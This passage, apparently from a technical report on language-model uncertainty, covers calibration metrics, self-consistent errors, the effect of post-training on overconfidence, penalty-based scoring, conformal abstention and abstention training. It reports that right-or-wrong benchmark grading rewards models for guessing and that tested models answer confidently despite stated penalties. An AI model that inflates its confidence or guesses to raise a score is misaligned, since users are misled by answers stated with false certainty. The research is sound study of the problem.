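### A calibrated model that is wrong about every exception

If the model in the earlier example answers "it flies" for each of 100 bird species with a confidence of 0.9, and 90 of the species can fly, its accuracy is also 0.9. All the answers fall in one bin, so ECE is zero however many bins the researcher uses, although the model is wrong about all ten flightless species.

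Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.9 to each of 100 answers, and 90 of them are right. All 900 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one are ties, so AUROC is 0.5. If a developer withholds answers with a confidence below 0.8, none are withheld. Raising the threshold above 0.9 withholds all 100, including the 90 right ones.

The Brier score of 0.09 does little to reveal the problem either. It is lower than the best score, 0.103, that ffrench-Constant and colleagues recorded for 15 commercial models. Those models faced harder questions, so the comparison shows only that a Brier score can be misleading when readers don't know how difficult the test was.

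Adjusting the confidence afterwards would not improve AUROC. Terven and colleagues, for example, fit a curve that converts raw scores to probabilities. Such a curve can repair calibration, but it leaves the order of the answers unchanged, and AUROC depends only on that order. In the case of the 100 species, there is only one confidence value to adjust.

A model that treated "birds fly" as a universal claim might answer with a confidence of 1.0, giving an ECE of 0.1. Lowering its confidence to 0.9 would remove the calibration error but not the overgeneralisation, because the model would still assign the same confidence to the rail flying as to a sparrow flying.

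### Calibration within groups

The remedy is to measure calibration separately for different kinds of question. Suppose 12 of the 100 species live on remote islands and only four of them can fly. The model is 33% accurate on island species, so it is overconfident about them by 57 percentage points. Of the other 88 species, 86 can fly, so the model is underconfident about them by about 8 points. These two errors cancel exactly when weighted by the number of species.

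*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) points out that a perfectly calibrated model could in the same way be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. If g(x) is 1 when a question and its answer x belong to a group and 0 otherwise, then for every group and every confidence p,

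P(answer is right | confidence = p and g(x) = 1) = p

The groups can overlap, so the rail might belong to "island species", "rails" and "birds with few mentions in print".

A developer could meet this condition for the two groups by giving answers about island species a confidence of 0.33 and the other answers 0.98. A threshold of 0.8 would then withhold 12 answers, eight wrong and four right. AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.88, and the Brier score would fall from 0.09 to 0.05. Calibration within groups therefore improves discrimination when the groups differ in accuracy.

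Choosing the groups is difficult. "Flightless birds" would be the ideal group, but a system that could identify its members would already have the answer. Useful groups have to be based on something visible in the question or the answer, such as the word "island". They also have to be large enough for their accuracy to be measured reliably. If one more species in a group of 12 can fly, the group's accuracy changes by about 8 percentage points.

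Calibration can differ greatly between languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that Llama 3 was well calibrated only in English, while Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. Calibration may also differ by place. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a test of chatbots by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found that several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact did not measure calibration, but a chatbot that always gave the English rule could look well calibrated across the UK, because most people there live in England, and still be overconfident with almost every user in Scotland.

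### Errors that a model repeats

A model that gives "it flies" a probability of 0.9 will write it in about nine samples out of ten, whether the bird is a rail or a sparrow, so drawing more samples would not expose the error about the rail. Disagreement between samples is a much better sign of an invented birthday, such as the three different dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai's. Agreement-based measures are therefore suited to detecting arbitrary guesses but are likely to miss errors that come from applying a familiar pattern too broadly.

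In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder it is to detect errors that a model repeats. They took each model's most probable answer to each question and drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. If the answer was wrong and all 16 had the same meaning, they classed it as a self-consistent error. They then tested how well several measures separated right answers from self-consistent errors and from errors that varied between samples. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA.

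| Measure | Errors that varied | Errors that repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Trivia probe combined with a probe of a second model | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Among the measures that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that varied between samples and the worst at detecting errors that repeated. Across four models and two sets of questions, its AUROC on repeated errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. This failure was almost inevitable given how semantic entropy is defined, because a set of identical answers has the lowest possible entropy, so no right answer can score lower. The results for the other measures are more informative because they show that repeated errors also tend to have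 high token probabilities and are harder to recognise from the model's hidden states.

*A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) and *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) describe the same weakness in agreement-based methods. This weakness may matter more as models improve. When Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of a larger model's errors.

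A second model can help because two models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) likewise found that whether a prompt produces a repeated error or a varying one depends on the model. But different models may well share an error that comes from a pattern common in all training text, such as "birds fly", and Tan and colleagues did not test this.

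### High confidence despite having the right answer

A model can be highly confident in a wrong answer even when it usually gives the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) began with questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They then asked the same questions with a new introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model's answer became wrong. For each measure of certainty, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers scored above it.

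Models made high-certainty errors whether certainty was measured by token probability, the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens, or semantic entropy. The errors were not just random. When Llama 3.1 8B answered trivia questions, 27% of the high-certainty errors that appeared with at least one of two prompt introductions appeared with both, compared with about 4% expected by chance.

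The researchers wanted prompts that would cause mistakes, so the range of 10% to 40% does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. One of the introductions even said that guessing was better than not answering. Still, their results show that a model can be highly confident in a wrong answer even when it has the right one. The GPT models made a similar error in accepting universal claims about animals, since they also accepted the exceptions when asked directly. *HACK* (2025) reports that such errors persist in larger models and in models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

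### How post-training changes calibration

Base models are often well calibrated even on open-ended questions. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question from a model, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. In more than 650 tests, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters.

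Nakkiran and colleagues give an explanation similar to the one Kalai and colleagues give for the term δ. If a base model were right about only 60% of the questions on which it is 70% confident, pretraining could still lower the average surprisal by making its favoured answers less probable. The model can make this adjustment only if it has information, before it writes the first word, about which answer it is likely to give. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such improvement is left. They conjecture that pretraining reaches this point, and their experiments support the conjecture.

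Reinforcement learning rewards good responses and does not penalise surprisal, so this argument gives no reason to expect models to be calibrated afterwards. In their tests, many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. This matches the decline in calibration that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in 2023.

Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions, and counted wrong answers with a token-probability confidence of at least 0.95. In all five pairs, the post-trained model made at least ten times as many of these errors as the base model. The preprint gives conflicting counts, so the exact figures are unreliable. For Mistral 7B, one set rises from 97 to 1,366 and another from 63 to 1,630.

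The share of confident answers that are wrong is a better measure of overconfidence than the number of confident errors, because post-training also increased the number of confident right answers. In a calibrated model, this share should be no more than 5%. For Mistral 7B, it rises from 4% to 25% on the first set of counts and from 1% to 15% on the second, so the post-trained model is clearly overconfident on either set.

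### Which stage causes the harm

Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that fine-tuning on example responses did little harm. Calibration became much worse after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) instead found that fine-tuning on instructions significantly damaged calibration, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback added little further damage.

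Huang and colleagues found a decline at every stage of Tülu 3, an openly documented model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the share of all questions that each version answered with at least 0.95 confidence, and the share of those answers that were wrong.

| Latest stage of training | Right and confident | Wrong and confident | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
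| Fine-tuning on example responses | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The data used at each stage may explain some of the disagreement. The 2023 study found that poor synthetic data and longer fine-tuning harmed calibration more, so two developers could run the same stage and get different results.

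DPO may cause overconfidence because of the shape of its loss. For a pair of responses, the loss is −ln σ(βΔ), where σ turns a score into a probability, β is a constant, and the margin Δ measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the other. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so the pressure to increase Δ doesn't stop when confidence matches accuracy. Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by capping the margin while training Mistral 7B. The capped version made 35% fewer confident errors than standard DPO after eight passes through the data, but only 2.4% fewer after one. The unlimited margin therefore matters in prolonged training, but the experiment gives little evidence that it causes the overconfidence seen after a single pass.

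The chat format accounts for some of the change. When Huang and colleagues removed it, three post-trained models still made between 4 and 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions. However, the base models' prompt included two worked examples and the post-trained models' prompt had none, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. Post-trained models can also be more sensitive to wording than base models, as *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found when it tested the chat and base versions of Llama 2 on rephrased questions.

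Some of the miscalibration caused by post-training is easy to correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a model trained with human feedback looked very miscalibrated, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. Post-training can also improve calibration when it is designed to. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training on stated confidence turned most of a model's errors into low-confidence ones.

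### Rare and common facts

Models answer questions about rare facts less accurately. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* that accuracy on a question is related to how many training documents mention both the subject and the answer. The lower accuracy is a bigger problem because, according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence does not fall by the same amount.

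Huang and colleagues tested models on questions from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which has more questions about obscure people and things. Among the answers that post-trained models gave with a confidence of 0.95 or more, between 9% and 21% were wrong on PopQA, compared with 3% to 9% on TriviaQA. These high-confidence answers were therefore two to three times as likely to be wrong on PopQA. The figures come from a preprint with conflicting counts, and the two sets differ in more than the rarity of their facts, but the gap appeared in every model.

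In PopQA, confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month, not for the most obscure ones. This fits Anthropic's research on Claude, which suggested that a half-familiar name is riskier than an unfamiliar one.

*Popular but Wrong* (2025) helps explain this confidence. When models failed to recall a fact, their wrong answers tended to be entities that were more popular than the right one, or that appeared more often with the subject of the question. Adding measures of popularity to the confidence score reduced the average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254 across six models, and ECE from 0.356 to 0.050. Like "island species" in the bird example, popularity helps identify answers for which the original confidence is too high.

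### Stated confidence in recent models

Chhikara's 2025 results show that measured calibration depends heavily on the choice of questions. GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, had an ECE of 0.07 on TriviaQA, where it was right about 90% of the time. On SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions, its accuracy was 35% and its ECE was 0.45. Offering four possible answers to each SimpleQA question raised its accuracy to 73% and reduced its ECE to 0.04, so good calibration on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence of good calibration on open ones.

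ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions about spatial reasoning, arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from early 2026, scored 0.103, and a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

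The paper concludes that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. The evidence is thin, because Gemini's Brier score matched Claude's to three decimal places, and Brier scores also depend on accuracy. The comparison with random guessing is more convincing, since some of the models that failed it had reasonable accuracy.

Averages can hide differences between types of question. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and book wording, but slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. Other models also tended to state 25% confidence on these questions, even though they guessed correctly much more often. None of the four categories tests exceptions to a familiar pattern, so a model with a good score could still make the kind of error made about the rail.

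Some scores also treat policy refusals as lack of knowledge. The researchers scored any refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence. Most refusals concerned the wording of books, and most of those were about copyright. A model that declined to quote a book therefore got the same score as one that did not know the word.

Calibration is much worse on very difficult questions. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The table gives averages over prompts that announced heavy penalties for wrong answers, although the size of the penalty hardly affected the models' stated confidence.

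| Model | Mean stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.499 | 0.485 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.580 | 0.516 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 0.741 | 0.672 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking | 76% | 0.474 | 0.424 |

All ten models had worse Brier scores than 0.25, the score a model would get by stating 50% confidence every time, however many questions it got right.

Thinking before answering lowered DeepSeek's mean confidence by 9 percentage points and, if nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence, raised its accuracy from about 11% to 29%. More reasoning also helped GPT-5 in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, where its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. But Qwen3-Next, which also reasons before answering, stated an average confidence of 94% on Humanity's Last Exam and had an ECE of 0.816.

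When confidence is measured by how often a model's sampled answers agree, reasoning can leave the model underconfident or overconfident. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason through grade-school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many individual samples disagreed with it, so the models were underconfident. They predict that reasoning will disturb calibration, because a model that hasn't yet worked through a problem has little information about which answer it will reach. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on those problems, but they were overconfident on harder, competition-level ones. A developer who changes how much a model reasons therefore needs to check its calibration again, with the measure of confidence that the finished system will use and the kinds of question it will face.

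## Deciding whether to answer: scoring rules and confidence thresholds

Even when a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, whether it should answer also depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. A pub quiz contestant who is 60% sure of an answer should give it, because a wrong answer scores the same as no answer, but a pharmacist who is 60% sure of a dose should look it up.

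### The break-even confidence

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and takes away k points for a wrong answer. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − k(1 − p)

This beats the 0 points for abstaining only when

p > k/(1 + k)

For each of four penalties, the table shows this threshold and the expected scores of three answers: a guess at a stranger's birthday, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, and one with a 90% chance.

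| Penalty k | Answer only if p is above | Birthday (p = 1/365) | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.99 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2.99 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −8.97 | −3.0 | 0 |

With no penalty, even the birthday guess is worth making. Any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes it a bad bet.

If a test also gives a points for abstaining, the threshold becomes (k + a)/(1 + k). A test that gives 0.75 points for "I don't know" and has no penalty for wrong answers therefore has the same threshold as one with a penalty of 3 and no reward for abstaining. The first test scores a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer as 1, 0.75 and 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives the second test's scores of 1, 0 and −3.

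The rule works only if the model's confidence is close to its real chance of being right. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, a model that reports 0.9 when its real chance is 0.6 will answer. Its reported confidence implies an average gain of 0.6 points per question, but it loses an average of 0.6.

Even a well-calibrated model needs a confidence threshold. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that a model could get every question wrong, state 0% confidence each time, and have no calibration error. Any threshold above zero would make this model abstain every time, which is what a user would want.

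### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models don't penalise wrong answers. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that admits when it is unsure and never hallucinates would score lower on such tests than an otherwise identical model that guesses instead of abstaining.

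Developers use test scores to choose training data, architectures and algorithms, so they may select models that guess. This is why Kalai and colleagues blame grading for the hallucinations that remain after post-training.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) examines the grading of ten benchmarks taken from four well-known leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than an invented answer. Language-model graders can also encourage guessing by marking a long wrong answer as right.

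Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some hardly test knowledge. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model can follow instructions such as writing a summary without commas, where "I don't know" would make little sense. The count is more informative for GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, which consist of difficult exam questions.

The clearest illustration comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues compared OpenAI's published results for a small GPT-5 model and the older o4-mini. For the 2026 paper, they repeated the comparison, both with the plain questions and with an added statement that only right answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. The 2026 figures differ somewhat from those published in 2025, but the pattern is the same.

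| Results | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2025 | GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Published in 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| 2026, plain question | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| 2026, plain question | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| 2026, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| 2026, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

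In the 2025 figures, o4-mini has higher accuracy than the other model, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just 0.05 points per error would reverse their ranking.

Telling both models to guess also reverses it. GPT-5-mini then answered about 62% more of the questions, but its share of right answers rose by only 6 percentage points. Roughly one in ten of the extra guesses was right, compared with more than four in ten of the answers it gave when it wasn't told to guess. It had therefore mostly abstained on questions it would likely have got wrong, but an accuracy score counts every abstention as a failure.

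This comparison also counts against a strong version of the argument. OpenAI released the small GPT-5 model even though its SimpleQA accuracy was lower than its predecessor's, so at least one developer does not simply choose the model with the highest accuracy. Kalai and colleagues prove that right-or-wrong grading creates an incentive to guess, but they do not measure how much of the guessing in current models results from that incentive.

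### Stating the penalty in the question

Several national exams already penalise errors, and Kalai and colleagues trace the statistical version of the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. They propose two additions: stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric, and doing this in the popular benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

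With a hidden penalty, a model cannot tell whether it should act like the quiz contestant or the pharmacist, and any penalty that the test's designer picks will favour some models over others. If the question states the penalty, a single model can do best at every setting by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below the threshold. The 2025 paper calls this behavioural calibration. Researchers can check for it by comparing how often a model is right and wrong at different penalties, without asking it for a confidence figure. (That paper pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, which is a slip. Its own formula gives 3, the figure in the later version.)

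Kalai and colleagues tested a simple hallucination filter on four models to show how grading affects a developer's choices. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The system abstained if they were not. The table shows average scores per question without and with the filter.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
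|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The filter lowered every model's accuracy because it can only withhold answers, so a developer who reports accuracy has a reason to leave it out. When wrong answers carried a penalty of 1, the filter raised every model's score.

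Kalai and colleagues also report that the filter helped at a penalty of zero when the question stated the scoring. Abstaining is pointless at zero penalty, so in this case they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of filtering. The result therefore does not show that withholding doubtful answers no longer lowers accuracy.

Without the filter, stating the penalty raised the four models' scores by between 0.03 and 0.20 points. The filter alone, a crude external check, worked better than stating the penalty alone for Gemini and GPT-5, and about as well for Grok and Claude.

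Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that penalties don't account for how a model distributes its uncertainty. Suppose two models answer that the retired surveyor was born in York, each giving York a probability of 0.6. One gives the remaining 0.4 to "I don't know" and the other to Hull. If she was born in Leeds, both lose k points, although the first model was closer to abstaining and the second had put all its probability on wrong towns. Burns proposes a score that distinguishes them. The criticism is fair if penalties are meant to describe what a model believes, but it matters less to a user, who reads "York" in both cases.

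Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Users rarely state a penalty when they ask a question, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. A model also needs to judge for itself how serious an error would be, because inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating how much weight a lift can carry. Sorting every reply into right, wrong or abstained leaves no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess York", or for a biography with one false sentence among forty true ones.

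### Coverage, risk and the risk-coverage curve

Developers can use selective answering instead of relying on the model to weigh the penalty. The model always produces an answer, and separate software withholds it if the model's confidence falls below a threshold. The system's coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

Suppose a model gives six answers about birds. The table lists them from most to least confident. For each answer, it shows the coverage and risk that result if the developer sets the threshold just low enough to include that answer.

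| Answer | Confidence | Right? | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sparrow flies | 0.97 | Yes | 17% | 0% |
| The swift flies | 0.95 | Yes | 33% | 0% |
| The island rail flies | 0.90 | No | 50% | 33% |
| The peacock flies | 0.70 | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| The wild turkey flies | 0.60 | Yes | 83% | 20% |
| The kiwi flies | 0.30 | No | 100% | 33% |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, here (0 + 0 + 0.33 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.33)/6, or 0.19. Lower is better. If both wrong answers were at the bottom of the list, the area would be 0.09, the lowest possible for a model that gets two of the six answers wrong. A random order would give 0.33 on average.

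The single confident error about the rail accounts for the whole difference between 0.19 and 0.09. It is also why lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the risk. Developers usually expect a stricter threshold to mean a smaller share of wrong answers among those given, but this can fail when a model applies a familiar pattern too broadly.

Coverage and risk also determine the score under a penalty. The average score per question is

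coverage × [1 − (1 + k) × risk]

so answering is worthwhile overall only if risk is below 1/(1 + k). With a penalty of 3, the break-even rule sets the threshold at 0.75 and lets through the sparrow, the swift and the rail. Two right answers and one wrong one give a total of −1, which is worse than abstaining on all six questions. A threshold of 0.5 would have scored 1 point. The rule is correct, but the model's confidence about the rail is not.

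Wang and colleagues use the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which equals 1 minus the AURC. It averages the accuracy of the remaining answers as the developer discards more of the least confident ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, it ranged from 0.041 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.533 for Gemini 3 Flash. Both measures depend on how many answers are right as well as on their order, so this gap does not prove that Gemini ranks its answers better. To compare rankings, a researcher has to measure each area against the best one possible at that model's accuracy.

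### Conformal abstention

The break-even rule takes confidence at face value. Conformal abstention instead sets the threshold by looking at how the model performed on questions with known answers, so it works with any score that ranks answers, however badly calibrated. Suppose a developer wants the system to give a wrong answer to no more than 5% of questions:

1. The developer collects a calibration set of 999 questions with known answers, from the same source as the questions that users will ask. The model must not have trained on them.
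2. The model answers all of them, and the developer records its confidence in each answer and whether it was right.
3. The developer starts with a threshold so high that the system answers nothing, and gradually lowers it. The number of wrong answers that get through can only stay the same or rise.
4. The developer stops at the lowest threshold that lets through no more than 49 wrong answers, and uses it for all new questions.

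The limit of 49 comes from the condition

(w + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where w is the number of wrong answers that get through, n is the size of the calibration set and α is the error rate that the developer will tolerate. Here (49 + 1)/(999 + 1) is exactly 5%.

The extra 1 counts the next user's question. If that question comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. At most 50 of the 1,000 have a wrong answer that gets through, even if the system answers the new question wrongly, so the chance that the new question is one of them is at most 5%.

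This guarantee holds regardless of the quality of the model or its confidence score, but a poor score reduces coverage. For example, a system using the model that gave every bird a confidence of 0.9 has to answer everything or nothing.

The 5% is a share of all questions, not of the answers given. If the system answers 490 of the 999 questions and gets 49 wrong, the risk is 10%. A stricter version of the method limits the risk. For each threshold, the developer uses the errors in the calibration set to work out how high the true risk could plausibly be, then picks the lowest threshold with an acceptable upper limit. This takes more data. Even for a single threshold fixed in advance, the developer needs at least 59 answers, all correct, to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 5%. Trying many thresholds takes still more data, since one may look good by luck.

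A limit on average risk also permits answers that a penalty would rule out. If a system gives 90 answers that are certain to be right and ten that each have a 50% chance of being right, its expected error rate is 5%, which meets a 5% limit on risk. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, it should withhold the ten uncertain answers.

The guarantee no longer holds when users' questions differ from the calibration questions. If the calibration questions resemble the earlier list of 100 bird species, of which that model got about 10% wrong, and the developer tolerates a 12% error rate, the system will answer every question. A user who then asks only about the island species will get a wrong answer two-thirds of the time, and the developer could not have predicted this from the calibration results.

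The threshold would serve the same user badly even if the overall mix of questions stayed the same, because the promise holds only on average across everyone's questions. The developer can set a separate threshold for island species, but must know in advance that they are a problem. A new model version, a new prompt or a different amount of reasoning also requires a new calibration set, because the old threshold was based on answers that the system no longer gives.

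### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Open rubrics are useful only if models act on them. In January 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether models do by stating a penalty in the prompt and varying it from 0.1 to 100, which moves the break-even confidence from 9% to 99%. They used ten models and three question sets: Humanity's Last Exam, the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond, and the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K.

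The models kept answering almost every question even when the penalties were high enough that they should have abstained often. Adding an instruction to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Overconfidence can't fully explain this. DeepSeek-V3.2 stated an average confidence of 85% on Humanity's Last Exam, and a model that is 85% confident should stop answering once the penalty exceeds about 5.7. Wang and colleagues measured how often models' decisions to answer or abstain matched the break-even rule, applied to each model's own stated confidence. At penalties of 10 or more, agreement ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model that answers everything and claims to be certain would match the rule every time, so high agreement is not necessarily a good sign.

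In the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, the four larger models abstained more as the stated threshold rose from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, in all cases but one. The size of this effect is hard to judge because the instructions at zero told the models never to abstain, so some of the change from 0 to 0.5 may come from lifting that ban. The models still abstained too little. Without the filter, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

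Zong, Li and colleagues (*I-CALM*, April 2026) added more to the prompt. They asked models to state their confidence, announced the payoff for each outcome, and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point and "I don't know" earned 0.4. By the formula above, a model should then answer only if its confidence exceeds 0.7.

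They also dealt with a common problem in measuring abstention, which is that a model can lower its risk simply by answering less. Whenever a model abstained, they asked it again and required a best guess. They could then calculate the share of wrong answers it had withheld and the share of right answers it had given. Adding the two shares and subtracting 1 gives a score for how well the model chose when to abstain. The score is 1 if the model abstains on exactly the questions it would get wrong, and 0 if abstention is unrelated to whether its guess is right.

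The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA. The last column gives each method's score under the announced payoffs, calculated from its coverage and risk.

| Method | Coverage | Risk | Errors withheld | Right answers kept | Abstention score | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | 5% | 99% | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22.0% | 88% | 47% | 0.35 | 0.45 |
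| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32.3% | 66% | 82% | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 35.5% | 64% | 81% | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The full I-CALM prompt made GPT-5 mini abstain on 44% of questions instead of 3%, and most of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. The prompt also improved the model's calibration, but a threshold on stated confidence did slightly better at the same coverage. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, the prompt led to better choices about which questions to answer than the threshold did. Averaged over the three models, the prompt's abstention score was 28.7% higher than the best alternative's at the same coverage. A plain instruction to say "I don't know" had inconsistent effects, and reduced Llama's coverage to 0.2%.

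The last column suggests that GPT-5 mini does not maximise the announced payoffs, and Zong and colleagues do not claim that models do. The model would have earned 0.40 points per question by never answering, more than it earned with the I-CALM prompt. A model that followed the rule with calibrated confidence would also have had a risk below 30%.

All three studies find that models answer too often for the stakes they are given, but they differ on whether stating the stakes changes anything. The choice of models does not explain the difference, because a small GPT-5 model appears in all three papers. It abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions without being encouraged to and on 3% of PopQA questions, and it was among the models whose behaviour hardly changed under penalties in the January study.

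The type of question is a more likely reason. SimpleQA and PopQA test recall of isolated facts, which a model either recalls or doesn't, and models may have some internal signal that a name is unfamiliar. Most questions in the January study require reasoning, and a model that reasons its way to a wrong answer may have no comparable signal that it is wrong.

The wording may matter too. Kalai and colleagues and Zong and colleagues offered points for abstaining, whereas Wang and colleagues only announced a penalty for errors. The two schemes can have the same threshold, but a model may respond to them differently. Zong and colleagues found that the announced reward for abstaining had a stronger effect than anything else in their prompt. However, Kalai and colleagues also tried the penalty wording in a small check and found similar performance, so the wording may explain little of the disagreement.

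Until models respond more reliably, a developer who knows the penalty can apply the threshold in software or build the same payoffs into training. Wang and colleagues tried the first option, withholding answers when a model's stated confidence fell below the break-even threshold. At high penalties on Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. No model scored above zero, the score for never answering, because the models stated high confidence in too many wrong answers.

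## Training models to say they do not know

Abstention training changes the model so that it writes "I don't know" in reply to questions it would probably get wrong, whereas a confidence threshold in software leaves the model unchanged. Developers can fine-tune the model on examples of abstention or use reinforcement learning with a separate reward for abstaining.

### Fine-tuning on the questions a model gets wrong

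Nobody can list the questions that every model should decline, because models know different things. The earliest methods therefore used each model's own mistakes as labels. Zhang, Diao and colleagues introduced R-Tuning in 2024, and Cheng, Sun and colleagues built "Idk" (short for "I don't know") datasets the same year. Both methods follow roughly the same steps:

1. The model answers training questions to which the developer already has the right answers.
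2. The developer labels each question as known or unknown, depending on how the model did.
3. Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer the known questions and express uncertainty about the unknown ones.

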